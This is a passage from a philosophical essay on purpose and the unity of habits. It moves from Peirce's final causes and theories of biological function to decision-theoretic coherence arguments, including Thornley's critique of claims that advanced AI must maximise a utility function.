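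Peirce was aware of such cases. In 1898 he had suggested calling these processes "finious", in case "teleological" was too strong a word. Short thinks that this caution was right and that the definition of 1902 was too broad. He proposes that a final cause is a type of outcome that is *selected for*, which requires two things:

1. Outcomes of that type exist because they are of that type.
2. This is not simply because the type covers most of the equally probable possibilities.

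The gas meets the first condition but not the second. When a person chooses something for its effects, both hold. Short argues that they can also hold when nobody does the choosing, and that Darwin's theory is therefore teleological.

Peirce compared Darwin with the physicists who studied gases. They could not follow a single molecule, and Darwin could not say what would happen to a single variation, but both could explain what happens in the long run. Short develops the comparison with an example. If some animals happen to see a little more sharply than others and leave more young as a result, a particular shape of lens may become common *because* it gives sharper sight. A different lens with the same effect might have spread instead. Each birth and death has ordinary efficient causes, and no single mechanism does the selecting, but in Short's view we still have to mention the type, sharper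 sight, to explain why such lenses tend to accumulate. On this reading, Darwin showed how there could be natural purposes, rather than removing purposes from nature. Short adds that neither natural selection nor a species has a purpose itself, because nothing selected them for their effects.

Short extends this to behaviour within an animal's lifetime. Some animals vary their behaviour more or less at random until they get a certain type of result, and then stop varying it or repeat what worked. This is also a kind of selection, and Short takes the type of result to be the purpose for which the animal acts. So if the woman tried one path after another until she found slopes with plenty to look at, and then kept to those, her walks had that purpose, even if she never put it into words.

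The amendment has some odd results. A heat-seeking missile, unlike Peirce's bullet, does swerve when its target turns. Short denies that it shows final causation, because its corrections are perfectly mechanical and do not involve selection among random variations. Yet he accepts a chess computer that improves by random trials as a good example of Peirce's idea. He defends excluding devices like the missile by saying that few people are tempted to speak of their purposes. This is weak evidence, since people readily say that a missile is trying to reach its target. But his account does explain how there can be a standard of success, which the broad definition leaves out. A gas that lingers in a corner has not failed at anything, whereas a lens that gives blurred sight has. Short reserves the word "mistake" for agents that can correct themselves, such as a dog that barks up the wrong tree,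 so Aristotle's deformed offspring would be failures but not mistakes.

### Hulswit's broader reading

Hulswit thinks that Peirce did mean to include the gas, although in a weak sense. His article criticises Ernst Mayr, who wanted to explain goal-directed processes by built-in programs. On Hulswit's reading, Peirce holds that every event has an efficient cause, is part of a process with some general tendency, and contains an element of chance. Peirce therefore does not divide processes into mechanical and purposive ones, and those we call mechanical merely have a negligible degree of finality. Peirce once wrote that even gravity could count as a final cause, since it destines things to approach the centre of the earth.

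*Natural Classes* gives Hulswit good support, since Peirce says there that the relation between a law and the force that obeys it *is* final causation. Short acknowledges the passage but replies that it conflicts with Peirce's own definition, because a mechanical law does not produce a constant type of result by varying steps.

Hulswit is probably the more faithful interpreter, but Short's version is more useful for understanding agents. If a falling stone has a final cause too, we learn very little about the woman's habits by being told they have one. Hulswit can say that they have a higher degree of finality, but he ties this degree to how far a process departs from strictly deterministic laws. That can't measure how far a purpose unifies someone's habits, because becoming more erratic would not make her habits more unified.

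### What a forming purpose rules out

Suppose the woman sells her notebooks at fifty and becomes a solicitor. An admirer might say her real purpose had always been careful description, first of plants and then of contracts. If a purpose can keep developing, what could show that the admirer is wrong?

*The Law of Mind* gives little help. Peirce says there that ideas influence one another without losing all their "arbitrariness and caprice", and that we do not know how far the unifying process goes. Drawing on Short's earlier work, Hulswit suggests that new ends arise by chance but must be ways of fulfilling a more general end already operating. For instance, someone who sets out to write about Peirce's view of efficient causes may end up writing about final causes instead, but both serve the more general aim of writing about Peirce's cosmology.

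This helps only if we can identify the general end before we see what happens. Otherwise we can always move to a more general one, from *plants* to *careful description* to *doing something worthwhile*, until it excludes nothing. The constraint is also false of some ends that people acquire. Short himself later describes how a purpose can become independent of whatever gave rise to it. Well-fed dogs still chase rabbits, and people who first wanted wealth for what it could do may come to want it for its own sake. Hulswit, too, allows that a main purpose may turn into another.

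Even so, a vague end can rule things out. Peirce's best illustration comes from 158 balance-weights that Flinders Petrie dug up at the ancient trading town of Naucratis, all based on an Egyptian unit called the ket. In *Natural Classes*, Peirce considers 144 of them, which imply values for the ket between 137 and 152 grains, with hardly a gap. This is far too much variation for merchants weighing precious goods to one standard. Peirce inferred that the makers had probably aimed at five standards, and that the weights clustered around each one, with fewer further away.

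The makers' purposes were imprecise but still made some weights much more likely than others. Because the clusters overlapped, nobody could tell from an intermediate weight alone which standard its maker was aiming for. If Peirce had proposed a new standard for every weight that didn't fit, he would have explained nothing. Similarly, the admirer redescribes the woman's purpose each time she does something unexpected.

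*The Purposefulness in our Thought* (Gava, 2008) describes another way an indefinite end can guide someone. Peirce inherited from Kant the idea that a philosopher should begin with a vague conception of the whole system. This conception guides the search for order but does not specify how to arrange the parts, which depends on what the philosopher finds. Similarly, the woman may know that her drawings need some order before she has any idea what it should be. Until she finds one, she will be dissatisfied with a heap of loose sheets.

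We can therefore test a developing purpose at a given time, even though we can't predict where it will lead. If someone had fenced off the hills when the woman was forty, she either would or would not have looked for the same plants elsewhere, and that fact shows what her end was then. It is harder to say whether a later end develops an earlier one or simply replaces it. Continuity doesn't settle this, because every stage of a life influences the next, even in a life that falls apart. A better rule would be that the later end has to answer a question the earlier one left open, while still ruling out most of what the earlier one ruled out. Arranging the plants by family meets this condition, but becoming a solicitor does not, since at forty she would have regarded a month spent on contracts as wasted. This rule goes beyond anything in Peirce's essay, but his theory needs something like it.

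### The cost of treating kinds as real

Peirce ends *The Law of Mind* by saying that his theory brings with it "a logical realism of the most pronounced type". Realism here is the view that general kinds are real and not just names for groups of similar things. A nominalist, who denies this, could say that a person's purpose is only our summary of her many walks and drawings, whereas Peirce thought the purpose governed them.

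How controversial this view is depends on how much of Peirce one accepts. The least controversial part is the claim that dispositions are real, so that the woman's readiness to turn towards plants is more than a list of what she has done. Plenty of philosophers with no interest in Peirce would agree. Many would reject Short's further claim that a type of outcome, which has no place or date, can itself be a cause.

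Peirce himself went much further. In 1892 he held that general ideas are living feelings and that matter is "mind hide-bound with habits". In 1902, in *Natural Classes*, he claimed that ideas have a power of "finding or creating their vehicles", so that the soul belongs to the idea rather than the reverse. He offers little argument for this, saying that the evidence stares us in the face every hour and that anyone who can't see it needs to be born again.

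He also says that an idea nobody has thought of, unless it is altogether dead, exists by being *about to* enter some mind and work in the world. For the years before the friend's question, it is safer to say that she had a present tendency that could have led to a book, since this needs only real dispositions. If we said instead that the idea of the book already existed in Peirce's sense, its existence would depend on what was about to happen, and the theory was supposed to do without the future. It would also be unclear whether the idea was ever real if she had died a year before the question.

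Gava's reading of Peirce makes the theory even easier to accept. He argues that Peirce's talk of purposes is primarily about how we must think when we inquire, and that whether there really are purposes in nature is a separate question. Unlike Kant, Peirce thought that inquiry might answer it. But because this reading leaves that question open, it can't show that a purpose literally unified the woman's habits, only, at most, that we should look for one.

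### Growth and the personal creator

Immediately after his argument about personality, Peirce says that a philosophy that makes growth a basic feature of the universe is inseparable from the idea of a personal creator. He sees a difficulty with this. He believes that we perceive other people's personalities directly, so we should perceive God directly too, and then it is hard to understand how anyone could doubt that God exists. His only answer is that the most obvious facts are not always the easiest to notice.

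Peirce's account of character doesn't depend on his early cosmology. He begins with the growth of persons and draws a conclusion about the universe, but someone can accept that characters grow while denying that growth is basic to the universe as a whole. Short leaves the cosmology out of the theory of final causes, partly because Peirce developed the theory about ten years later.

Peirce's account of character also limits what sort of creator there could be. Aquinas's archer knows where the arrow should land before he shoots it. If a creator had settled all of the woman's ends in that way, her life would only carry out a predetermined purpose, and by Peirce's argument she would not be a person.

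## Natural selection and self-maintenance as sources of purpose

Few biologists would accept Peirce's living ideas, but most would say that hearts are for pumping blood. Philosophers who want to defend such statements without adding anything strange to nature have mostly appealed either to a trait's history of selection or to the way a living thing maintains itself now.

### There because of what it does

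In *Functions* (1973), Larry Wright proposed a simple formula. The function of X is to do Z when two conditions hold:

1. X is there because it does Z.
2. Z is a result of X's being there.

According to the leading theory, zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. If so, deterring flies is the function of the stripes. Hearts make a thumping noise, but that isn't why animals have them, so the noise is only a side effect.

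The formula is too broad. Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who connects a laser to a tank of chlorine with a rubber hose. The hose springs a leak, and the gas knocks the scientist out before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it lets out gas, and the gas escapes because the leak is there, but nobody would say the leak has a function.

The selected-effect theory addresses this problem by specifying the kind of "because" Wright needed. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, holds that, roughly, a thing has a function if it is a copy of earlier things that did the same job, and exists because they did it. The leak is not a copy of earlier leaks, so it doesn't meet this condition. Stripes do have such a history, and it runs forwards in time. The stripes of earlier zebras kept off flies, so those zebras left more young, which inherited the stripes.

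Inheritance alone doesn't make something a function of the heart, since hearts are reliably red as well as good at pumping. Karen Neander's definition, which Buller quotes, also requires that the effect contributed to the ancestors' fitness and thereby caused selection of the genes behind the trait. Pumping meets this condition, unlike redness. Buller thinks looser statements of the theory, which seem to count redness as a function, are only shorthand for the stricter one.

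The theory also accounts for malfunction. Garson compares having a function to being someone's sibling, which depends on history rather than present abilities. A diseased heart therefore still has the function of pumping, even if it can no longer pump. In his view, though, selection explains only why zebras in general have stripes, while a particular zebra's own inheritance and development explain why it has them.

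Millikan's theory has an odd consequence because it makes function depend entirely on history. If molecules came together by accident and formed an exact double of the woman who draws plants, the double would set off for the hills at five with her pencils. But the double's heart would not be for pumping blood, and if she scratched an itch, the scratching would have no function. Millikan accepts this. She wants to say what purposes are, much as a chemist says that water is H₂O, rather than describe what people have in mind when they speak of purposes. She compares the double's heart to fool's gold, and points out that nothing nearly so complex has ever come about without a history of selection.

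Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defends the same theory but thinks Millikan was wrong to base it on a rejection of conceptual analysis. Their disagreement matters for a common objection, that William Harvey discovered the function of the heart two centuries before Darwin. Millikan can easily answer that people could recognise water before they knew any chemistry.

Real novelties are a bigger problem for this theory than imaginary doubles. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023) point out in *Biological functions are causes, not effects* that a useful new mutation has no history of selection, so on this theory it has no function in the first animal to benefit from it. People form new habits all the time, and most have no counterpart among their ancestors' habits.

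### Selection among habits in one life

The psychologist B. F. Skinner thought that behaviour also undergoes selection within a single life. In a preface quoted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, he writes that natural selection prepares an animal only for a future like the past that shaped it. Operant conditioning partly makes up for this. It works by the kind of trial and error that Short described. A rat that happens to press a lever and gets food, for example, will press it again.

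Garson has extended the selected-effect theory to cover such cases. On his version, a trait's function is the activity that caused it to reproduce more *or* last longer than its rivals in a population. In one of his examples, an infant finds that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a softer one. The piercing cry persists for this reason, so Garson says its function is to attract the father. Nothing has reproduced, but he thinks requiring reproduction is arbitrary. We accepted the original theory because it shows how a function can explain something and how a thing can fail to perform its function, and the extended theory does both.

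Critics reply with the example of rocks on a beach, where soft rocks wear away and hard ones remain. The hard rocks have lasted because they are hard, yet hardness doesn't have the function of resisting erosion, and a rock that crumbles has not malfunctioned. Garson answered that selection happens in a population, whose members affect one another's chances, whereas rocks scattered on a beach erode independently. But rocks in a pile grind against one another. He then required each member to interact with many others, and his critics replied that rocks in a tumbler do this too. Garson now accepts that one form of the objection calls for a substantial revision of his theory.

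Going back to reproduction wouldn't solve the problem. Kenneth Schaffner described a machine that duplicates any ball bearing that falls into a gap. Smooth bearings fall in more often and soon outnumber rough ones, but their smoothness isn't for anything. Habits are more like living things than rocks in that they compete for the same hours and limbs. Still, these examples suggest that something can last because of its effect without having a purpose. It also seems to matter whether the effect benefits somebody, and a rock has no interests that erosion could harm.

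Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, argues that Millikan's original theory can already handle new habits. He uses her example of a chameleon and assumes, for illustration, that its colour is for camouflage. The mechanism that colours the chameleon's skin has the function of matching it to whatever the animal is sitting on. If the animal sits on something that no chameleon has sat on before, the mechanism has the function of producing the right colour for that surface, and the resulting colour has the function of hiding the animal. Similarly, the mechanisms by which people form concepts could give someone's new concept of democracy the function of storing information about democracies, although democracy played no part in human evolution.

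A new habit can therefore have a function before it has succeeded, as long as an evolved mechanism for learning produced it in roughly the normal way. This is a good answer to the objection from novelty. Roloff acknowledges that it doesn't help with the first animal to carry a useful mutation, because no mechanism had the function of producing the mutation.

### Why many functions do not make one goal

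Selection of either kind gives functions to habits one at a time. Suppose the woman kept up her walks because she slept better after them, her drawing because her friends praised it, and her Latin because she enjoyed the sound of Virgil. Each habit would have a selected effect, but the effects would have nothing to do with one another or with a book on the local plants. Selection would give her habits a common purpose only if the same kind of result had sustained them all. She may, for example, have kept doing whatever led her to notice something new about a plant. But that is a claim about her past, and the fit between her habits doesn't show that it is true.

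Functions can even conflict. On Garson's theory, the brain's reward system may have an evolved function of pursuing food and sex and, in an addict, an acquired function of pursuing cocaine instead. Garson regards this as an interesting consequence of his theory rather than a problem for it, and he seems right about functions. But if a habit's function were automatically the agent's goal, the addict would have two opposed goals simply because two selection processes had produced conflicting functions.

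The rat that keeps pressing its lever after it has lost its appetite for the food shows how a habit's function can differ from the animal's goal. Getting food is still the function of the pressing, because that is why the pressing persisted, but it is no longer the rat's goal.

### Okasha's argument from unity of purpose

Biologists nevertheless often speak as if a whole animal had a goal. They say that a worker honeybee eats eggs laid by other workers because she wants the queen's offspring to survive instead. Okasha doesn't think the bee really wants anything, since her nervous system is too simple and her behaviour too rigid. "Want" here is a metaphor for the evolutionary function of what she does. He asks what the metaphor adds, given that biologists already have the notion of function, and his answer goes roughly as follows:

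1. Functions belong to traits, and biologists can identify them one trait at a time.
2. Goals, wants and attempts belong to the whole animal.
3. We can treat the whole animal as pursuing a goal only if its traits contribute to a single overall goal.
4. The overall goal of an evolved animal is its fitness, meaning roughly its success in surviving and reproducing. So its traits must have evolved because they contributed to this.
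5. That requires the genes behind the traits to have the same evolutionary interests.
6. In most animals this is very nearly true, so treating them as agents captures a real pattern that a list of functions leaves out.

Okasha takes the two parts of this unity, goals that cohere and actions that serve them, from human agency. Everyone falls short of this unity sometimes, but if someone falls short too often, we can no longer explain her actions by her goals. In extreme cases, we can't say what she believes or wants.

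One of Okasha's three examples of an animal whose unity partly breaks down is the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. Some males carry a variant of the X chromosome that kills all their Y-bearing sperm, leaving them with far fewer working sperm than other males. The variant can spread despite this harm because a male with it passes his X to every one of his offspring. If an ordinary male fathers 100 offspring, about 50 inherit his X chromosome, whereas if a male with the variant fathers only 60, all 60 inherit his. If the variant reduces a male's offspring to a fraction *f* of the normal number and has no other effects, it spreads whenever *f* is greater than ½. The sperm-killing therefore benefits the X chromosome while harming the fly's reproduction, which its courtship promotes.

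The ant's climb up a blade of grass every evening benefits the fluke, not a part of the ant's own genome. Okasha says the ant behaves as if it were pursuing two incompatible goals. A biologist could not explain the climbing by what is good for ants.

The third example is an imaginary gene that makes a female mouse kill any of her pups that lack a copy of it. Such a gene could easily spread, although selection would favour genes elsewhere in the genome that suppressed it. (Flour beetles have similar genes, called *Medea*, which kill any of a mother's offspring that don't inherit them.) We can explain why the mouse kills her pups, but we can't say she is trying to leave as many surviving offspring as possible.

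Okasha compares the fly and the ant to a person whose goals conflict, and the mouse to a person whose action frustrates her own goal. This distinction is not very sharp, because the fly's sperm-killing also frustrates its goal of leaving offspring. But his argument doesn't depend on it, because in all three examples a trait has a good evolutionary explanation unrelated to the animal's own success.

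Such conflicts are common on a small scale, but animals have evolved ways to suppress most of them. Fair meiosis may be the most important. Each of an animal's two copies of a gene normally has an equal chance of getting into any given sperm or egg. A gene can then do better only by helping the animal have more young, which helps the animal's other genes too. Okasha also mentions programmed cell death and the inheritance of certain cell components from only one parent, which prevents rival lines of those components from competing within the same animal.

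Okasha concludes that an animal's traits can literally serve a single end, and that biologists can test whether they do, but that calling this end the animal's goal is still usually a metaphor. He makes no claim about the unity of human minds, and he takes no position on the biologist Robert Trivers's speculation that conflict between genes from the mother and genes from the father gives people a "maternal self" and a "paternal self".

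However, the comparison raises a difficulty for the idea that reinforcement unifies a person's habits. In a well-regulated genome, fair meiosis means that a gene usually does well only if the whole animal does. Nothing in a single life corresponds to fair meiosis, so a habit can persist at the expense of all the others. If the woman starts to drink in the evenings, for example, the habit may last simply because the first glass is pleasant, even if it ruins the next morning's walk.

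### Whose purpose is it?

*The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* makes the more radical objection that natural selection, not the animal, is the true cause of goal-directed behaviour. On this view, an animal inherits a rule that connects everything it senses to what it does. A swallow, for example, flies south when the days shorten because it has inherited a rule for doing so. Selection explains why swallows have this rule rather than another, so the swallow no more causes its own behaviour than a robot lawnmower does.

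The comparison with a lawnmower is misleading. We can trace the mower's purpose to someone who built it because they wanted short grass. Selection doesn't want anything, as Short also noted, so if the purpose isn't the swallow's, it isn't anyone's. And even if selection explains where the swallow's ability came from, the swallow can still be the one exercising it, just as the woman reads Latin herself although a teacher taught her.

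Even so, the objection exposes a weakness in the selected-effect theory. If a trait's function depends only on history, then nothing about the living animal makes its purposes its own, which is also why the accidental double has none. *The Deliberation Model* reserves agency for situations that selection could not have settled in advance, where an animal must weigh several goals in circumstances unlike those its ancestors faced. García-Valdecasas and Deacon instead look for purpose in the work that keeps an animal alive. They describe selection as a passive filter that can only block or let through traits that are already doing something useful, so the benefit must come before selection.

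### Kant's tree

Immanuel Kant gave the classic description of a thing that works for its own benefit in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). He called something a natural purpose if it is both cause and effect of itself, and gave the example of a tree. A tree produces other trees of the same species. It also produces itself, since it grows by turning the matter it absorbs into its own substance. Its parts also preserve one another. The tree produces its leaves, but would die if repeatedly stripped of them.

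In a watch, too, every part is there for the sake of the others. But one wheel doesn't make another, and the watch can't replace a missing part or repair itself. It needs a watchmaker to do these things.

Kant nevertheless refused to say that we can know that trees have purposes. He thought we can understand how a whole determines its parts only by supposing that somebody had an idea of the whole beforehand, as a watchmaker does. We don't observe anyone designing a tree, and Kant did not think that mere matter could have intentions. He concluded that the organisation of living things is, strictly speaking, unlike any kind of cause we know.

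Kant thought that biologists have to study a tree *as if* everything in it had a purpose, because this tells them what to look for. An anatomist who finds an unfamiliar organ asks what it does for the animal, and often finds out. But Kant considered this a rule for inquiry, not a discovery about what trees are. He thought it absurd to hope that another Newton would explain even a blade of grass by laws that no intention had arranged.

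### Organisation that maintains itself

Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich argue in *What Makes Biological Organisation Teleological?* (2017) that we no longer need Kant's caution. The organisational account they defend starts from the fact that living things wear out and need a constant supply of energy to stay as they are. Their processes also need *constraints*, which are structures that channel a process without being used up while it happens. Blood vessels, for instance, channel the flow of blood. Over a longer period the vessels decay, and the cells that repair them need the oxygen the blood carries.

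When the constraints in a system depend on one another in this way, the system helps to produce the conditions of its own existence. Mossio and Bich take those conditions to be its goal. This circular dependence doesn't require future events to act on the past, because it unfolds over time. Today's blood flow maintains the vessels that will channel tomorrow's.

This account gives functions to parts directly. Barandiaran and Rama argue in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* that the heart is for pumping because the liver, the lungs and the other organs rely on its pumping to maintain themselves and the whole body. They need it to pump at a certain rate, so the account also gives a fairly detailed standard of success, which a failing heart does not meet. Because the heart's function depends on the other organs' reliance on it, the accidental double's heart would have a function as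 soon as she appeared. So would a useful mutation in the first animal to carry it. Someone who finds the selected-effect theory's conclusion about the double absurd has a good reason to prefer this account.

A candle flame also keeps itself going, since its heat melts the wax that feeds it. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) warn that if any stable system counted as an agent, flames, hurricanes and thermostats would too. They ask whether a system regenerates the constraints that make it what it is. A flame doesn't make its own wick, whereas a cell rebuilds its own membrane and enzymes.

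López-Díaz and Gershenson define a final cause as what a component or process contributes to the continued existence of the organisation that makes it possible. Their general theory of agency emphasises that constraints act, decay and regenerate at different speeds. It separates four properties that people often run together:

- *Autonomy*: the system regenerates its own constraints, although it takes in matter and energy from outside.
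- *Goal-directedness*: what it does tends to keep it viable.
- *Agency*: it anticipates what may happen and adjusts its dealings with its surroundings accordingly.
- *Open-endedness*: it can rebuild the standards and abilities that determine what counts as viable for it.

They do not present these as successive stages of evolution. The distinction between the second and the third is the most useful here, because it allows something to have an end without being an agent. But "continued existence" describes most human ends poorly, since the woman could live just as long without knowing any Latin.

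### Goals in a network of habits

Barandiaran and Rama try to close this gap by arguing that habits form a second self-maintaining system, which the body supports but which has its own standards. They start from the claim that even a single habit maintains itself. They compare it to a riverbed, which channels the water that carves it deeper. Each time someone acts on a habit, she strengthens the nerves and muscles that produce it, and often rearranges her surroundings so that she will do it again.

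A habit on its own, however, "resembles more a parasite than a proper subject". This fits the woman's evening drinking well. An agent with an identity exists only when many habits depend on one another, so that acting on one can help or harm the rest. Her early rising makes the walks possible, the walks give her something to draw, and tiredness after a long day keeps her from going out. Habits connected in this way need certain conditions to survive as a group, much as a body does.

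For Barandiaran and Rama, a goal is a *second-order constraint*, a pattern of tension that shapes how someone moves among her habits. They call it a category mistake to treat a goal as one more element in the network. They illustrate the idea with a ball rolling across an elastic sheet. The slopes guide the ball, and its weight changes the slopes as it rolls. The low point that the ball approaches is an attractor, a state towards which a system tends from many starting points. They acknowledge that the analogy has limits, because an agent is not a passive ball and can help to shape the sheet.

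They also see why a goal can't be *just* an attractor. If whatever state a system ends up in were its goal, nobody could fail at anything, and the ultimate goal of every living thing would be death. So they add conditions about what the agent does during and after the behaviour. Something must start the behaviour in relation to the goal, and the agent must be able to correct for disturbances and find ways round obstacles. Once she succeeds, she must move on to something else. If she fails, she must adjust and try again, try another method, or give up in a way that makes sense given her other goals, rather than blindly repeat the same movement.

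Goals are also nested. Someone at a party who wants ginger ale in a particular glass needs both the drink and the glass, but she can look for each in several places. If there is no ginger ale in the fridge, she tries a shop. If every shop is shut, she may settle for iced tea, because she only wanted the drink to feel at home among her friends. Barandiaran and Rama put the maintenance of the whole network of habits at the top of this hierarchy.

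One test of the account uses a well-known mistake that infants make between about eight and twelve months old. An experimenter hides a toy at place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it at place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant reaches for A again. More trials at A make the mistake more likely, and letting infants stand up for the trials at B makes it less likely.

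Barandiaran and Rama interpret the error as a conflict between two tendencies. Repeated reaching towards A has created a habit, and a raw habit tends only to repeat itself, while the infant's memory of where the toy went draws the infant towards B. This is a real mistake because the infant wants the toy and the habit gets in the way. Infants look towards other people more often after searching in the wrong place, which suggests that they expected to find the toy. The evidence for some of the other conditions is weaker. To show that infants were pursuing the toy, it is important to know whether they go straight on to try B, but Barandiaran and Rama found little published research on this and rely on what experimenters told them.

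The experiment supports the claim that a goal and a habit can compete, but not the further claim that every goal ultimately serves to maintain the network. Bad routines are a problem for this further claim. A person may drink because he is lonely, miss work because he drinks, and become lonelier because he has lost his job. These habits sustain one another, as good habits also can. If self-maintenance were the highest standard, someone who helped him stop drinking would be damaging his identity. A defender could reply that his drinking threatens his body or other habits that matter to him. This is often true, but then whether the helper damages his identity depends on which of his habits we count as part of him.

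The woman's standards don't seem to come from self-maintenance either. If she draws a toothed leaf with a smooth edge, she has made a mistake, even if the prettier drawing pleases her friends and makes all her habits more secure. Barandiaran and Rama can explain the mistake by the nested goal of producing an accurate book. But this traces her standards to self-maintenance only if she pursues that goal in order to keep her habits going. We still need a reason to think she does, since finishing the book might well end several of those habits.

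### Ends that cost the agent its life

Self-sacrifice is a more extreme case of the same problem. A honeybee worker that stings a mammal usually dies, because the sting tears out of her body. The selected-effect theory explains this easily because Neander's definition refers to *inclusive* fitness, which counts an animal's effects on the reproduction of its relatives. Colonies whose workers stung intruders produced more new colonies, so the function of stinging is to defend the colony. On a simple organisational account, however, stinging can't have a function, since it destroys the organisation that produced it.

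Defenders of the organisational account can reply that the organisation being maintained is larger than the individual organism. Cristian Saborido, Mossio and Alvaro Moreno argued in 2011 that parents and offspring belong to a single organisation that maintains itself across generations. They used this to explain the functions of reproductive organs, which an animal doesn't need to stay alive. Similarly, the sting could have the function of helping to maintain the colony. García-Valdecasas and Deacon likewise take the worker's sacrifice to show that a function depends on who or what benefits. Appealing to a larger organisation explains the sting, but it makes defence an end of the colony or the lineage and not of the bee.

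Enlarging the organisation is less plausible for a prisoner who starves herself to death in protest. She may belong to a movement, but her protest is her own, and it may do the movement no good. Barandiaran and Rama distinguish the body from the network of habits, so she could be giving up her body to remain the person she has become. But her habits will die with her. They also allow that an agent can be drawn towards a goal it can't reach, as when a migrating bird heads for a breeding ground that a changed climate has ruined. So her established character could lead her to refuse food, whatever the consequences for that character. In that case the network explains her refusal, but her refusal is not for the sake of maintaining it.

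Selection doesn't identify her goal either. Nobody learns to starve to death by being rewarded for it, and her ancestors probably did not leave more descendants by doing so. Selection may explain her loyalty and stubbornness, each of which could have lasted because of its other effects. Her death would then be a by-product of traits that serve other functions, even though it is part of a protest that she chose and that organises everything she does while it lasts.

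## One utility function behind many habits

The prisoner who starves herself in protest is easy to describe in decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. She ranks dying in protest above living in submission, and she acts on that ranking. Decision theorists ask whether her choices are consistent, and they need not ask where the ranking came from or whether it is good for her. On this approach, an agent's habits are unified when one utility function ranks all the outcomes they lead to.

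### Four axioms and a theorem

Suppose the woman who draws plants would most like to see a printed book, would settle for a pamphlet, and would least like her notebooks to stay in a box. We then know her order of preference but not how far apart the outcomes are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes a way to measure the distances, which Frank Ramsey suggested in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later developed. We offer her a gamble between the book and the box, and vary the odds until she finds it as good as getting the pamphlet for sure. If she does so when the chance of the book is ¾, and we score the box 0 and the book 1, then the pamphlet scores ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = ¾. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so we could equally score the box 1, the pamphlet 4 and the book 5.

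This method assumes that she values a gamble at the average of its prizes, weighted by their chances. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out when an agent's preferences have this form. They considered preferences among *lotteries*, which are options whose outcomes have known chances, and used four axioms:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
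- *Transitivity*: if she likes one lottery at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, then she likes the first at least as much as the third.
- *Independence*: if she prefers one lottery to another, she still does when we mix each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery. If she prefers the pamphlet to the box, she must prefer a coin toss between the pamphlet and new boots to a coin toss between the box and new boots.
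- *Continuity*: if she ranks three lotteries as best, middling and worst, then some mixture of the best and the worst is better than the middling one, and some mixture is worse.

Many people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, accepting a small risk of death, as continuity implies. The same people say they would never risk their lives for ten dollars, which is why continuity may look wrong.

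According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of *p* × *u* over its possible outcomes, where *p* is the chance of each outcome. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

The theorem therefore shows only that we can *represent* certain preferences by a utility function, not that the agent has a goal inside her that produces her choices. As the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains, we can treat utility as basic and derive what the agent should prefer, or treat her preferences as basic and derive the utility. If we start from her preferences, saying that she goes out because going out has more utility for her explains nothing, since the utility only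 summarizes what she prefers.

The same preferences can also fit very different states of mind. Suppose the woman thinks the chance of rain is ½, and scores a dry walk 6 and a wet one 2, so that a walk is worth ½ × 6 + ½ × 2 = 4. Now suppose instead that she thinks the chance of rain is ¼, but cares twice as much about anything that happens in the rain and two-thirds as much about anything that happens in the dry. A walk is still worth ¾ × 4 + ¼ × 4 = 4, and she makes the same choice in every case. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* distinguishes two views of such examples. Constructivists see no real difference between the descriptions, because both summarise the same preferences. Realists think that an agent's beliefs are part of what causes her preferences, so a description can fit every choice she makes and still be false of her.

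The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that consistent preferences may also fail to serve an agent's real ends. If the woman always preferred tidying her desk to drawing, the theorem could supply a utility function that she maximised by tidying, even if she thought she was wasting her life. To call her tidying a mistake, we need a standard that is not simply derived from her preferences.

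### Do incoherent agents lose out?

The axioms need a justification separate from the theorem. The usual argument for transitivity, which philosophers call the money pump, is that people who violate it can lose money for nothing. Suppose the woman owns a print of an orchid. She would swap it for a gentian and the gentian for a fern, but she prefers the orchid to the fern. A dealer lets her make both swaps and then charges her a pound to have the orchid back. She ends up with her original print and one pound less, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

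Some writers on AI safety have built a more ambitious argument on this idea:

1. Unless a utility function can represent an agent's preferences, the agent is liable to choose a course of action that is worse than another one available to it in some respect it cares about, and better in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not do this.
3. So utility functions will be able to represent the preferences of such systems.

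Thornley (2023) replies in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem establishes the first premise. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not mention losses. "Dutch book" arguments show that some agents will accept bets that together guarantee a loss, but they concern degrees of belief and put no limits on preferences. The complete class theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments remain, but they depend on further assumptions about how the agent will behave.

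Thornley's main target is completeness. An agent who prefers neither of two options may be indifferent between them, or she may have a *preferential gap*, and a small bonus can reveal which. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot we add a dollar to. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when we add a dollar to the egg, because she has no view about which is better.

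An agent with such a gap can seem open to exploitation. Suppose she has the egg and a trader offers her the album for it. She doesn't prefer the egg, so she may accept. The trader then offers to return the egg for a dollar. She doesn't prefer keeping the album to having the egg and a dollar less, so she may accept again. She would then be back where she started, minus a dollar.

However, her preferences don't force her to make both trades. Thornley suggests that she adopt a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. She will then refuse to buy the egg back at a loss after giving it up. He also argues that the policy never requires her to act against her preferences, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose the policy forbids her to take P, because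 she turned down something better, and leaves her only Q, which she likes even less than P. Then both P and Q are worse than what she turned down, and she would have foreseen this and not turned it down.

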